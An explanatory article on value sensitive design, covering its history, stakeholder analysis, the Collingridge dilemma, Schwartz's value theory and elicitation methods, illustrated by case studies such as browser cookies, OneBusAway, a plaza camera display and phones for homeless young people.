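# Value sensitive design: methods and simulations for finding which values an application affects before it is deployed

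## What value sensitive design is and why it starts early

Value sensitive design is an approach to building technology in which designers judge a system by human values, such as privacy, fairness and autonomy, as well as by the older criteria of reliability, efficiency and correctness. It began in the United States in the 1990s, and researchers have since applied it to web browsers, heart implants, city planning software and wind farms. Its practitioners try to work out which values a technology will affect, and whose, while the design can still change. They do this partly by reasoning and partly by talking to people. Other researchers have added formal models and computer simulations to show where values will conflict.

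### Origins and core claims

*Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019) traces value sensitive design to a 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computer design. Friedman first used the name in a 1996 article. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they set up the Value Sensitive Design Lab. David Hendry, also at Washington, later co-wrote the 2019 book, the fullest statement of the approach.

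Value sensitive design arose when it did largely because the personal computer and the Web were moving computing out of universities and large companies and into homes. Philosophers in computer ethics were already clarifying concepts such as privacy, and social scientists were examining what happened after organisations installed new systems, but neither group had much to offer an engineer with a design to finish. Two other research communities, one of them Scandinavian and closely tied to labour unions, did build technology, but both concentrated on the workplace. Friedman and Kahn wanted an approach that would work for any technology, setting or value. The founders chose "value sensitive" over "value-centered" and "value-based" because the other two names implied that values would dominate everything else in the engineering.

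The central claim of value sensitive design is that people and technologies shape each other. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) gives the example of a screwdriver, which works very well for turning screws, passably for prying things open or digging up weeds, and not at all as a pillow. Similarly, an office calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail makes it easy to hold staff accountable and hard for them to keep anything private. A design's features therefore make some values easier to serve and others harder, but they don't determine the outcome, because users respond. Friedman and Hendry describe a newspaper that installed a system letting editors open reporters' unfinished drafts without asking. Once the reporters found out, some began hiding drafts in files with obscure names.

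A designer who accepts this claim can't tell from a system's specification alone how it will affect values. Ease of use doesn't show that a system respects people's values either. Friedman and colleagues borrow an example from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen: a program that checks unemployment claims for fraud by asking applicants a long series of personal questions might be very easy to use, but many people would still object to it.

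### Values, stakeholders and tensions

The definition of "value" has changed over time. In 1997 Friedman restricted it to matters of human welfare and justice, excluding preferences such as tea over soda. By 2006 it covered whatever a person or group considers important in life, which could include morning tea. The current working definition, in Friedman and Hendry's book, is "what is important to people in their lives", with the emphasis on ethics and morality. It is something of a compromise between a factual question, which a researcher could answer by asking people, and a moral filter, which the definition doesn't explain how to apply.

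The 2006 paper also offers a starter list of thirteen values that often come up in system design, including privacy, trust, autonomy, accountability, freedom from bias, calmness and environmental sustainability. It presents the list as incomplete. Friedman and Hendry worry that any such list favours the values on it and the people who recognise themselves in those values. But without a list, a team has to start from nothing on every project.

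Value sensitive design considers the values of both direct and indirect stakeholders. Direct stakeholders interact with the technology or its output. Indirect stakeholders are affected by the technology but rarely or never use it. The standard example is a medical records system. Doctors, nurses and insurers use it, while the patients, whose privacy is at stake, may never use it. The same person can hold both roles at different times. A police officer with a camera in the patrol car is a direct stakeholder on duty and an indirect one when walking past a colleague's car off duty.

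A value tension arises when serving one value, or one group's values, makes it harder to serve another. Software that lets parents track a teenager's phone serves the parents' concern for safety but takes away some of the teenager's independence. One person can also have conflicting values, such as wanting friends to be able to call at any hour and wanting an uninterrupted afternoon. Friedman and her collaborators originally called these tensions "trade-offs", but came to think that the word encouraged designers to give up on one of the values too soon. Sometimes a design can keep both values reasonably intact, for example by allowing anonymity for some kinds of information and requiring a known source for others.

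### Three kinds of investigation: the case of browser cookies

Value sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers reason about who the stakeholders are, which values are involved and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, they study people using interviews, surveys, experiments or any other social science method. In a technical investigation, they examine which values the technology's existing mechanisms help or hinder, or work out how to build a new mechanism that supports values better. Designers can do the three in any order, and they normally go through them more than once in a project.

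An early project on web browsers, which Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues began in 1999, went through all three. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser so that it can recognise the browser later. Shops use cookies to remember a basket, and advertisers use them to follow people from site to site. Friedman and colleagues cite a US Federal Trade Commission finding from 2000 that 59% of the websites that collected identifying information did so without telling visitors or asking their consent, and a Harris poll from the same year in which 88% of users wanted sites to ask.

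The team started with the value of informed consent and the conceptual question of what it requires online. Drawing on the Belmont Report, a set of American ethical guidelines for research on human subjects, they broke informed consent into five criteria. "Informed" requires disclosure (accurate information about the likely benefits and harms) and comprehension (the person interprets that information correctly). "Consent" requires voluntariness (nobody coerces or controls the decision), competence (the person has the mental, emotional and physical capacity to decide) and agreement (a clear chance to accept or decline, and to withdraw later).

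In *Cookies and web browser design* (2001), Millett, Friedman and Felten evaluated existing software against the five criteria, which is a backward-looking technical investigation. They examined five years of changes, starting in 1995, in Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, the two main browsers of the time. By the end of that period, cookies were more visible and users had more options for refusing them. But the researchers identified six remaining problems, some of them basic. The browsers displayed some facts about a cookie, but not what harm or benefit might come from accepting it. Internet Explorer users who wanted no third-party cookies, which are set by a company other than the site on the screen, had to decline them one at a time. And a newly installed browser in 1999 still accepted every cookie without telling the user, as in 1995.

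The team then carried out a forward-looking technical investigation by modifying Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. They added a sidebar that showed a coloured entry each time a site set a cookie, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. Users could click on an entry to read about that cookie and manage it immediately, or carry on browsing.

In the empirical part of the work, the researchers evaluated the unfinished design as they built it. This led them to a sixth criterion that the conceptual work had missed, minimal distraction. If a browser asks for consent to trivial things, people may have stopped paying attention by the time a serious request arrives. If the requests become a real nuisance, people will accept or refuse them all automatically, and their consent will mean little. The team then added the new criterion to its definition of informed consent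 online.

The researchers had chosen informed consent before they began, so no investigation discovered that value. Because they had a working prototype to try, their evaluations did reveal a condition on informed consent that nobody had thought to write down. This was a real but modest discovery, and it is weaker as evidence for the method as a whole. The team presented the project as a proof of concept, with no comparison group, and an ordinary usability team might well have noticed the same nuisance.

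### The case for acting early, and the Collingridge dilemma

*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017), which describes 14 methods, lists the claims that value sensitive design shares with related approaches, including that designers should raise questions of value early in the technical work. The cookies project shows why, because it came late. By 1999, cookies had been in wide use for years. The researchers could redesign a browser sidebar, but in *Some Conclusions from Our Work*, a 2001 University of Washington lecture slide on the project, they concede that some remedies had become difficult or impossible because they required changes beyond the browser.

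But a team that starts early knows less. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change but its harms are unknown, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the car. Its design was easy to alter in 1908, but nobody could have predicted smog or the problems with leaded petrol. Decades later the problems were obvious, but too much else depended on the car for it to be changed easily. Technologies grow around one another in this way, so changing one means changing many.

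Collingridge thought that attempts to predict better were doomed, and advised designers to favour decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that this advice depends on the prediction it rejects. Keeping decisions easy to correct costs money, because somebody has to monitor for errors and keep alternatives open, and a developer who knows nothing about the likely errors can't say how much to spend on this. In 1908 nobody could have priced a programme to monitor air pollution from cars, because nobody knew that cars would pollute the air. Croy's answer is that prediction comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was also a new technology, but people could foresee its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could have foreseen those of the petrol car.

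Croy seems to have the better argument. Value sensitive design depends on early prediction, because without it there would be no use in asking stakeholders or running simulations before launch. If predictions can be partly right, a method can be useful without foreseeing everything, as long as it improves on ignorance by enough to justify the time and money it takes. Whether it does so is an empirical question.

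Friedman and Hendry accept that designers "simply cannot anticipate" all the ways people will adopt or subvert a technology. Friedman and colleagues therefore recommend designing systems so that they can be corrected later, much as Collingridge would. Their example is UrbanSim, a simulation of how a city region develops over twenty years or more. Its programmers kept the component models separate and stored the results in a database, so that when residents raised a new concern, the team could add a measure for it without rebuilding the whole system.

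### Schwartz's theory of basic values

Many researchers who need a ready-made account of values turn to psychology, particularly to the work of Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz defines values as beliefs, linked to emotion, about desirable goals that motivate action. He identifies ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

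The ten form a circle. Neighbours on it rest on similar motives, so one action can often serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to clash. They fall into four groups on two axes:

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
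| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism | Self-enhancement |

Hedonism is on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement. According to Schwartz (2022), people everywhere experience the conflicts along both axes, and those between power and universalism and between tradition and hedonism are near-universal examples.

*An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) draws on findings from 82 countries. Individuals differ a great deal in which values they put first, but the average ranking is similar in most societies. The theory arranges ten values in a circle, though the number ten is less firmly established than the circular arrangement. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) divides the same circle into 19 values and tests that division on 6,059 people in ten countries.

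Schwartz and Friedman use "value" in slightly different senses. Schwartz describes what motivates people without claiming that it ought to, so his list includes power because people pursue it. If a manager wants software that records every keystroke the staff make, Schwartz's theory may explain this as a pursuit of power or security. A value sensitive designer must also ask whether the staff have a claim to privacy that the manager's wishes shouldn't override. Schwartz's theory also covers life in general, and its ten values don't include informed consent, the value at the centre of the cookies project. The closest is self-direction. *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design* (Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless recommends the theory to teachers as a framework for helping students agree on a project's values. Builders of agent-based models,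 simulations in which many separate agents follow rules and affect one another, have also used it.

### Which values, what conflicts, and which should prevail

"Finding the values" in a design covers three questions that need different kinds of answer: which values are at stake, how they conflict (for whom and under what conditions), and which should prevail when they do. In the cookies project, noticing that distraction matters is part of the first question. Working out how many requests for consent people will tolerate before they click without reading is part of the second. Whether an advertiser's income should count at all against a visitor's consent is part of the third, which data about browsers or users can't settle.

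Schwartz's theory gives a fixed answer to the first question and a general prediction about the second, but it does not address the third. Value sensitive design leaves the first question more open, since its lists are only prompts. On the third, Friedman and Hendry say that their work on stakeholders supplies no principled way to weigh one group's interests against another's, and they leave the final judgement to the designer. The order of the questions also matters, because a mistake in the first carries through to the others. For example, a simulation of consent and advertising income cannot show a conflict with distraction if it has no variable for distraction.

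## Finding the people affected and the sources of values

To find which values a technology affects, designers first have to decide whose values to look for. In value sensitive design, they do this with direct and indirect stakeholder analysis. Organisations commonly use stakeholder analysis to set a project's scope, and Friedman and colleagues widened it to include institutions and whole societies. Another of their methods, value source analysis, separates stakeholders' values from those of the designers and of the project itself.

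### Stakeholder analysis, step by step

Designers start on paper by listing every role that people could play in relation to the technology and sorting the roles into direct and indirect. They define each role clearly enough to handle awkward cases, such as an urban planner who runs the UrbanSim simulation at work and also lives in the region it models. For each role, they then write down how the technology might help or harm people, and which values each benefit or harm involves. Sometimes the value is obvious, as with an invasion of privacy, but a robot that keeps someone company raises questions of accountability and identity as well as psychological welfare.

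Friedman and colleagues also ask designers to justify, with argument or evidence, each group they include, and say that the reasons for leaving a group out can matter just as much. The designers then talk to people and correct their list of groups. Junior employees may need a way to raise concerns without risk to themselves, and advocates may have to speak for people who can't take part.

*Using Technology to Revolutionize Public Transportation* (Watkins, 2011) describes how the OneBusAway team went through these steps. OneBusAway gives bus riders in greater Seattle real-time arrival information. More than 40,000 people a week were using it, but the developers had based nearly all of it on their own experience as riders. They wanted to know what to build next.

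The riders were the direct stakeholders. The team divided them by age, gender, economic circumstances, disability, whether they had another way to travel, and what they carried, such as bicycles or pushchairs. The indirect stakeholders included bus drivers, dispatchers, schedulers, employers, elected officials and people who don't take the bus.

Thinking through the harms on paper already revealed several tensions. Requiring drivers to press a button to report a full bus might distract them from the road. Published punctuality figures could expose individual drivers. If riders reported how full a bus was, one in a hurry could falsely claim that the wheelchair spaces were taken, to keep someone in a wheelchair from boarding and delaying the bus.

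The team then asked riders and drivers for their views. Riders' complaints included rude drivers, and one obvious response was a tool for rating routes and their drivers. The six drivers interviewed had mixed feelings about ratings and worried about discipline from the agency and abuse from passengers. None of them minded the live arrival times, because they regarded working in public view as part of the job. But they saw a route's long-run punctuality record as a violation of their privacy, and many feared punishment for delays they couldn't control.

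The drivers also said they sometimes run early or late on purpose at the start of a route because they know what traffic to expect further on. Some thought that publishing their punctuality would make them keep to the timetable, while others thought it would make the buses less punctual. A tool for reporting on the buses could therefore change how the drivers drove them.

The team set aside its ideas for rating drivers and neighbourhoods and for publishing historical arrival times, and concentrated on service alerts and on trip planning with live arrival times. It also recommitted to supporting text messages and the web for riders without expensive phones.

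Bus drivers were an obvious group to consider, and the team had listed their privacy as a concern before it interviewed anyone. The interviews showed that drivers accepted live information but not accumulated records, and the team used this distinction to decide which tools to build. It couldn't tell how common these views were from interviews with six men found through the drivers' union, so it later mailed a survey to 500 randomly chosen drivers and received 253 usable replies.

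Transport planners might still have overlooked the drivers. Watkins, Ferris and colleagues (2013) point out in *Beyond Context-Sensitive Solutions* that planners already had a practice for respecting community values, but that this practice usually focused on a project's surroundings rather than the people it would affect.

### The camera in the plaza

*The Watcher and the Watched* (Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, 2006) started from a study of whether a live picture of the outdoors could give office workers some of the psychological benefits of a real window. The researchers mounted a high-definition camera on a university building, pointed it at a plaza with a fountain, and covered an office window just below the camera with a 50-inch screen showing almost the same view. The office workers were the direct stakeholders. The researchers then asked who else the installation would affect. The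 people who crossed the plaza and appeared on the screen seemed to them an obvious group.

They surveyed 750 of these people. Most were not alarmed. Only 22% thought that the display violated their privacy, and 85% picked at least one neutral word, such as "curious", to describe their reaction. But many more objected when the researchers asked about showing the pictures elsewhere:

| Where the live picture appears | Men who said "not all right" | Women who said "not all right" |
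|---|---|---|
| Office in the building, with a window | 19% | 28% |
| Office in the building, without a window | 21% | 35% |
| One apartment half a mile away | 37% | 59% |
| One apartment in Tokyo | 35% | 57% |
| Thousands of local homes | 32% | 52% |
| Thousands of homes in Tokyo | 34% | 55% |
| Millions of homes worldwide | 33% | 54% |

Forty-five percent accepted all seven arrangements, 16% rejected all seven, and the rest accepted some and rejected others. The researchers had expected more objections to a larger audience, but in that last group more people objected to an audience in a single nearby apartment (80%) than to one in thousands of local homes (66%). The interviews suggested this was because a large audience might include someone who could help in an emergency.

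For these interviews the researchers recruited another 120 people, half of them women, in four groups of 30. One group stood in the plaza and one sat in the office with the live screen. The other two groups sat in the same office without the screen and had to imagine it, one facing the real window and the other facing a closed curtain.

Men at the live display objected to the seven arrangements much less than men in the plaza did, while women objected about equally in both places. Friedman and colleagues suggest that women feel more vulnerable, for instance to stalking, and keep that concern whatever role they are in. A team that had tested the live display only on men in the office would have heard almost no objections.

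The study is weaker evidence that stakeholder analysis finds new values. The researchers chose to study privacy and asked about it by name, and they concede that their figures may be an upper limit on people's concern. Interviewees still brought up other values, and when explaining an objection they appealed to informed consent (38% on average) more often than to privacy (29%), although the groups were too small for statistical tests on these reasons. Nine in ten interviewees were aged 18 to 25. University of Washington's *When it comes to privacy, gender matters* (2006), a press release about the study, reports a similar pattern in a follow-up at the University of Stockholm.

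The same person can also give both points of view. Friedman and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Czeskis and colleagues of a phone application that parents use to monitor their teenagers. Participants judged it first as direct stakeholders, for example as the parent of a teenager who uses the application, and then as indirect stakeholders, such as the parent of a teenager whose friend's parent uses it. Someone who wants to know where their own child is may feel differently if another family's software could reveal that location. The researchers later used participants' views to decide which data the application shouldn't collect.

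Because the person and the technology stay the same, a role switch shows fairly directly how much a judgment depends on position, though the order of the questions could also affect the answers. But it relies on imagination, and the plaza study suggests that people may not be able to predict how using a technology will change their view of it. Men who only imagined having the screen answered much like the men in the plaza, and only those actually sitting in front of it were less concerned, though each group had just 15 men.

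### Value source analysis and UrbanSim

Designers' own values can enter a system without anyone deciding that they should. In a value source analysis, the team lists three sets of values separately. Project values are those the project has openly agreed to support, perhaps after a public process or as a condition of funding. The team can later judge the system against them. Designer values are the personal and professional commitments of the people building the system. Stakeholder values are those of the direct and indirect stakeholders, who may disagree with one another.

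According to *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System* (Borning, Friedman and Kahn, 2004), the simulation system UrbanSim is meant to help citizens and local governments compare the long-term results of transport and land-use decisions. People bring strong and conflicting values to these decisions, including equity, environmental protection, economic expansion and property rights.

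The designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had committed to representativeness, which meant treating environmental values even-handedly alongside others such as economic development. A team with this leaning could easily, without any dishonesty, build detailed measures of pollution and crude measures of business growth. Residents who cared about jobs would then find little in the simulation to support their case. The designers recognized the gap between their own values and the project's, so they added periodic design reviews to check that the system served the project's values.

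Friedman and colleagues recommend that teams also describe their own backgrounds in their publications. For example, researchers working with recorded interviews from the international tribunal for Rwanda stated which of them came from North America and which from Rwanda, described each group's experience, and said that they worked independently of the Rwandan government and the United Nations.

Both precautions depend on designers knowing and admitting their own biases. Design reviewers who share an outlook may all miss the same omission. Value source analysis can reveal a bias that someone on the team already suspects, but the team needs outsiders to find one that nobody suspects.

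### Where the list of stakeholders ends

The main weakness of stakeholder analysis is that the category of indirect stakeholders has no clear limit. In the plaza study, Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that everyone, including future generations, could count as one. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) ask whether the same is true of public-facing AI systems. One of their examples is the volunteer moderators who closed more than 8,000 Reddit forums in protest at the site's data deals with AI companies. If everyone is a stakeholder, the designer has to judge whom the team listens to.

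Friedman and colleagues recommend that designers first think of as many indirect groups as they can, then give priority to groups that the technology affects strongly, particularly where there is a moral issue, and to large groups that it affects somewhat. Their rule gives no way to compare a few people who would suffer badly with many who would suffer a little.

Watkins had to compare more than 75 possible tools in this way. The OneBusAway team considered stakeholders' concerns, technical feasibility and how much people depended on the bus. A tool for blind riders with no other transport might therefore rank above one for a larger group who could drive instead. Watkins accepts that these criteria don't provide a formula and that the final ranking is a judgment call.

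Kegalle, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services*, try to replace some of this judgment with measurement. They studied shared e-scooters in Melbourne using three months of records of where and when trips started and ended. They calculated what share of these start and end points lay within 10 metres of a footpath or cycle lane, or within 60 metres of places such as offices and homes. They also trained machine learning models to find which features of an area best predicted the number of trips.

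The scooter trips started and ended mostly beside footpaths and, less often, cycle lanes. Kegalle and colleagues therefore gave priority to pedestrians and cyclists, and ranked local businesses and public transport operators lower. They also gave priority to local councils, because the councils regulated the scooters rather than because of the trip data. They then interviewed 23 people, including six pedestrians and six cyclists from the busiest part of the city.

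Another researcher could at least check the ranking by repeating the calculation, and could dispute the distances. But the records cover only where people pick up and leave scooters, not where they ride them. Being near scooters often is also different from being seriously harmed by them. A blind pedestrian who trips over a badly parked scooter once a year barely affects the figures, but Friedman's rule would put such a person first. The data were also more useful for ranking groups than for finding them, since the researchers had already identified most of the groups from academic papers, news articles and policy documents.

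In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) question the concept of a stakeholder. They imagine software that judges use in sentencing to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They take value sensitive design's definition of a stakeholder and add the claim, which they also attribute to value sensitive design, that designers should value a person's perspective if and only if that person is a stakeholder.

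Judges are clearly among the people affected by software that courts use to assess risk. The owner of a for-profit prison is too, because the owner earns more if the software overestimates the risk and courts send more people to jail. This implies that designers should value the owner's perspective, a conclusion Ajmani and colleagues find absurd.

They argue that the definition also leaves out people it should include. Their example is an alien legislator, properly elected by the people of Earth, who lives light-years away and has no personal stake in anything that happens here. The software can't affect this legislator, who therefore isn't a stakeholder under the definition, although it seems reasonable to consult an elected lawmaker about sentencing. The example is deliberately fantastic because people could always argue that the software affects a human legislator in some way. The Melbourne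 councils are a more ordinary example, since they mattered because of their authority over the scooters, not how often they encountered them.

Ajmani and colleagues seem to be right that the concept of an affected person gives designers no grounds for refusing to seek a prison owner's advice. Value sensitive design requires a reason for leaving people out but provides no standard for judging that reason. A defender of the method could still reject the claim about whose perspective designers should value. A team can list the owner as someone the software affects and decline to seek the owner's advice, as long as it gives a reason. Listing the owner is even useful, because a person who profits from the software's errors may resist correcting them. The method also allows designers to consult people who aren't on the list.

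They test two repairs. The first comes from research on organisations and counts only legitimate stakeholders, meaning people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the prison owner, who isn't a client, but it would include a prison company that paid for the software, because the company would have a contract. The alien legislator is also a difficult case, because winning an election gives a lawmaker authority over the software without obviously creating an obligation to the lawmaker.

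The other repair keeps the original definition and adds a principle from critical race theory, a body of work on how racism operates through laws and institutions. Under this principle, designers should give priority to groups that society has systematically marginalised, so a person from a racial minority with a previous conviction comes before the prison owner. This gives a clear answer in the sentencing case, and anyone who disagrees can see which moral premise to dispute. It helps less when two marginalised groups want different things. Both repairs rely on a moral premise, about obligation in one case and justice in the other, that designers can't derive from a list of the people a technology affects.

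## Drawing out values with interviews, scenarios and prototypes

Once a team knows whom a technology will affect, it has to find out what those people care about. Asking them to name their values works badly, because people use many concepts they can't readily describe. For example, someone may object strongly to a camera in the lobby without being able to define privacy. Most elicitation tools (procedures for getting people to express what they value about a technology) therefore ask people to react to something concrete or to make something.

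### Interviews and questions of scale

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares questions but can follow up on anything unexpected. The researcher describes a technology, asks whether a particular feature is "all right or not all right", and then asks "Why?", whatever the answer. The participant's values appear mostly in the reasons they give for their judgement.

Friedman and colleagues give the example of an older person who dislikes a video system that lets relatives check on the home. Asked why, the person doesn't mind the family knowing that there are visitors but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asked why again, the person says there might be a new friend, who is none of the family's business. The first answer reveals a tension between wanting to reassure the family and wanting to control what they know. The second shows more about what privacy means to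 this person. A yes-or-no survey question would have recorded the person's dislike of the system but not the reasons for it.

Interviewers can also ask about a tension directly. They describe one person who likes the system for one reason and another who prefers an alternative for a different reason, then ask which person the interviewee agrees with more and why.

Friedman and colleagues recommend that a researcher studying a particular value first work out what it involves, then ask people about an everyday event or imagined situation in which it matters. Interviewees then don't have to define the value, which people find difficult, but the researcher has chosen it before the first interview. Other values can still come up when interviewees are asked "why?", as informed consent did in the plaza study.

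*Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* questions the assumption that values are inner preferences that researchers can identify by asking about them. The article analyses interviews with designers about values using discursive psychology, which studies what people do with their words. A designer who tells an interviewer "we take privacy very seriously" may be reporting a preference, defending an employer or both. Asking about a specific feature reduces this ambiguity, though people can still give the judgement they think the interviewer wants.

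Questions can also vary the scale of a technology while keeping everything else the same. In a 2011 study of online public records of house sales and political donations, Munson and colleagues asked how comfortable people would be with searches by state, city, postcode, neighbourhood, home address, last name, and first and last name. The answers show roughly where someone begins to object, which is more useful to a designer than learning that the person values privacy. For example, a site could offer searches by city but not by address. However, objections don't always grow with scale, as the plaza study showed.

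### Value scenarios

Designers have long written scenarios, short stories about someone using a feature. A value scenario covers more people and a longer period. Friedman and colleagues list six things to emphasise: implications for direct and indirect stakeholders, key values, widespread use, indirect impacts, longer-term use, and systemic effects. A single story needn't give them equal weight.

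Czeskis and colleagues wrote roughly twenty value scenarios before interviewing anyone for their study of phone applications for monitoring teenagers. In one, a colleague tells Paul, a widowed father, that any parent who doesn't use PhoneTracker is negligent. He is appalled at first, but eventually installs it secretly on his 14-year-old son's phone. He finds it comforting, but he also learns a lot about his son's best friend and wonders whether he is spying on that boy too. Then his son catches him looking at the website, and their relationship never quite recovers. The colleague's comment shows how a product can change what people expect of a good parent, including parents who would rather not use it.

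An invented example shows what a scenario can add to a list of features. Suppose a company proposes TrayCheck, a system for school canteens. It has cameras that record what each pupil eats, allergy warnings, popularity scores for dishes and alerts for parents. From this list, a design team would probably identify health, safety and the pupils' privacy as the values at stake. A value scenario might go like this:

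> Samir is eleven. On Thursdays he gives half his lunch to Joe, whose mother gets paid on Fridays. TrayCheck alerts Samir's parents that he isn't eating properly. When they ask him about it, he doesn't want to tell them about Joe, so he stops sharing. The head teacher tells Rosa, the cook, that her lentil stew has the lowest score in the district. Some of the pupils' parents ate that stew at the same tables. Rosa replaces it with pasta, as other schools already have. Four years later, an insurer offers families a discount for handing over their children's records. Joe's mother needs the discount, but his record shows that he hardly ate on Thursdays.

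The story brings in generosity between friends, Joe's dignity, Rosa's pride in her work and a small local tradition. It also raises a question of fairness, because the insurer's discount puts the most pressure on the poorest families. Joe's mother and Rosa never use the system. The insurer appears only because the story spans four years and the whole district has adopted the product.

The scenario gives the team guesses to check, such as whether pupils share food, and a reason to interview some cooks. It is not evidence that canteen cameras would have the effects it describes. The author chose to make Samir generous, and an author who had never gone hungry at school might not have thought of Joe.

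### Stories and maps by homeless young people

Researchers can also ask the people affected to write the scenarios, or to draw. In a value sketch, people draw how they understand a technology or a place and what matters to them about it. In one study of web browsers, users drew what they thought a "secure connection" was. One drew information encrypted on its way across the network, and another drew a box around a safe place on the web. The drawings made the difference between these beliefs obvious, and such beliefs affect what people are willing to type into a website.

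In *Improving the Safety of Homeless Young People with Mobile Phones*, Woelfer, Iverson and colleagues (2011) combined sketches and scenarios in Seattle's University District. Their 43 participants were 19 homeless young people, four staff from the agencies that serve them, two university police officers and 18 other people who lived, worked or spent time in the area. The researchers chose safety as their topic but deliberately left it undefined.

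The homeless young people, the agency staff and the police officers marked safe places in green and unsafe places in red on two maps, one for daytime and one for night. The young people marked service agencies 32 times, 28 of them as safe. They marked bars eight times and the street of student fraternity houses four times, always as unsafe. They marked the university campus on seven maps, six times as unsafe. One of them marked a main street as safe but drew a red box on it labelled "COP SHOP".

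All 43 participants then wrote a story about how a mobile phone could help keep a homeless young person safe. The story could be real or fictional, so that participants could disguise risky facts. One young man wrote a fairy tale in which three little pigs use a phone to warn one another about the big bad wolf. The researchers took the wolf to represent the police.

About half of the stories had much the same plot, in which something goes wrong and the main character phones for help. A designer could have guessed that one. Other stories were more surprising:

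- A young man wrote that phones don't keep people safe, because anyone who calls the police about a crime might get beaten up later for snitching.
- A young woman wrote that a hitchhiker who holds a phone to her ear is less likely to get picked up by a "weirdo". The phone needn't even work.
- Another young man wanted to record police officers when they harassed him.
- Another warned that an expensive phone might make a confrontation worse.

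The story about snitching shows why the most obvious safety feature, an emergency call button, could put the caller in danger. Bystanders can't tell whether someone is phoning a friend or the police. Woelfer and colleagues concluded that a phone for this group should support secret calls for help. They also suggested features for recording abuse, sending the recording to someone who could act on it, and alerting a frequently changing circle of trusted friends.

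This is better evidence of discovery than the cookies project or the plaza study. The researchers supplied the value of safety, but participants themselves brought up the rule against snitching when asked how phones could help. If anything, that question discouraged them from mentioning harm.

On the maps, the service agencies looked like safe places, but in the group discussions young people complained about how staff treated them, and one man said staff sometimes made him feel unsafe. A team that relied on the maps alone would have missed these complaints. Agency staff had recruited the young people, who drew their maps at a drop-in centre, and this may have made the agencies look better.

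Some young people also held information back. Three marked ordinary-looking places as safe or unsafe without explaining why. One participant said, "Letting people know where I feel safe, makes me feel less safe." For people who feel this way, taking part in the research can threaten what they value.

In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Liao and Muller (2019) describe a method in which a researcher begins a story, stops at a decision, and asks a participant to continue it. In their example, two parents who are going back to work order a robot nanny online. They copy their friends' settings and start to adjust the robot's personality, skin colour and gender, and then the participant takes over. The participant has to make a choice and explain it. But the opening also suggests what the choice is about, so someone who would have worried about the baby's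 attachment to a machine may write about skin colour instead. Liao and Muller had tried the method with only six volunteers and a short workshop, so their results are preliminary.

### Mock-ups, field trials and cards

People who only read or write about a technology may misjudge how they would feel about living with it, so researchers also build mock-ups. In a 2010 study on protecting pacemakers and other heart implants from attackers, Denning and colleagues showed patients rough versions of several security systems. One was a medical bracelet printed with the implant's password. Another was a tattoo of the password as a barcode, also available in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. The researchers kept the mock-ups crude so that patients would feel free to criticise them. Both the bracelet and the tattoo store a password, but patients would have to wear the bracelet in public or have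 the tattoo permanently on their skin.

A mock-up can also simulate a technology that nobody has built yet. In one study, children played noughts and crosses with an on-screen character that a person secretly controlled, then talked about whether it deserved moral consideration.

Participants can make the mock-ups themselves. Yoo and colleagues (2013) asked homeless young people, agency staff and police officers to build a phone for keeping homeless young people safe, using materials such as paper and clay. Each participant then picked one of 11 stories from Woelfer's study and tested their design against it, writing down what they would change to deal with the story or why the design needed no change.

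In a field trial, people use a working system in its real setting, as the office workers in the plaza study did. Longer observation can reveal tensions that nobody would think to ask about. In a 2012 study of two ecovillages, Nathan found that email sometimes conflicted with one community's commitment to equal access to information, because some members had little money or little experience with computers. By then, the villagers already depended on email. Field studies are probably the best way to find unexpected values, but they often find them late, an instance of the Collingridge dilemma.

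The Envisioning Cards are meant for teams that need something quicker. There are 32 of them, organised around four criteria:

| Criterion | Example of a card | The kind of question it might raise about TrayCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | Indirect Stakeholders | What happens to the cooks? |
| Time | Reappropriation | Could a school use the cameras to catch truants? |
| Values | Perceptions of a Value | Do pupils and parents mean the same thing by "healthy"? |
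| Pervasiveness | Political Realities | Who would oppose the system in a whole city? |

The questions in the last column are invented. A real card has a title and an evocative picture on one side, and the criterion, the theme and a short design activity on the other. Designers can work through the cards alone or with stakeholders. If they work alone, they supply the answers themselves, as with a scenario, so the cards can remind them to consider cooks but can't help them learn what cooks think.

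### The dispute over lists of values

Researchers disagree about whether teams should start from a list of values. In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche objected that value sensitive design's ready-made classification influences what designers notice. A designer who is already thinking of "privacy" and "autonomy" will tend to file people's remarks under those headings and may miss whatever doesn't fit. Le Dantec and his colleagues wanted designers to begin by studying the values people express in their own settings, and to do the conceptual work afterwards.

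Borning and Michael Muller conceded much of this in a 2012 paper. They accepted, in Liao and Muller's summary, that the approach leaned towards western, liberal and civic values. The advice that teams describe their own backgrounds also comes from the 2012 paper.

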